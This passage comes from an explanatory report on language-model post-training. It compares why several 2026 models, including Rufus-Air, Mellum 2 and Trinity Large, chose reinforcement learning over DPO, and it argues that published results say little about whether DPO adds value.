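Other developers use reinforcement learning where they could have used DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a public reward model for open-ended questions because it trains on the policy's own answers instead of a fixed dataset. To discourage padding, it reduces positive rewards for overlong answers. Mellum 2 goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that all of the reinforcement-learning prompts have a programmatic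 check, which avoids the noise of a trained reward model. Trinity Large also went from fine-tuning to a short stage of reinforcement learning, with a reward model only for prompts that have no clear right answer. But the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) calls the released model preliminary and its post-training light, so the absence of DPO may reflect a lack of time.

These choices are weak evidence about which method is best, because few published results isolate DPO's contribution. The OLMo 2 team published scores for its models after the DPO stage, but these do not show whether reinforcement learning would have reached the same final result without DPO.
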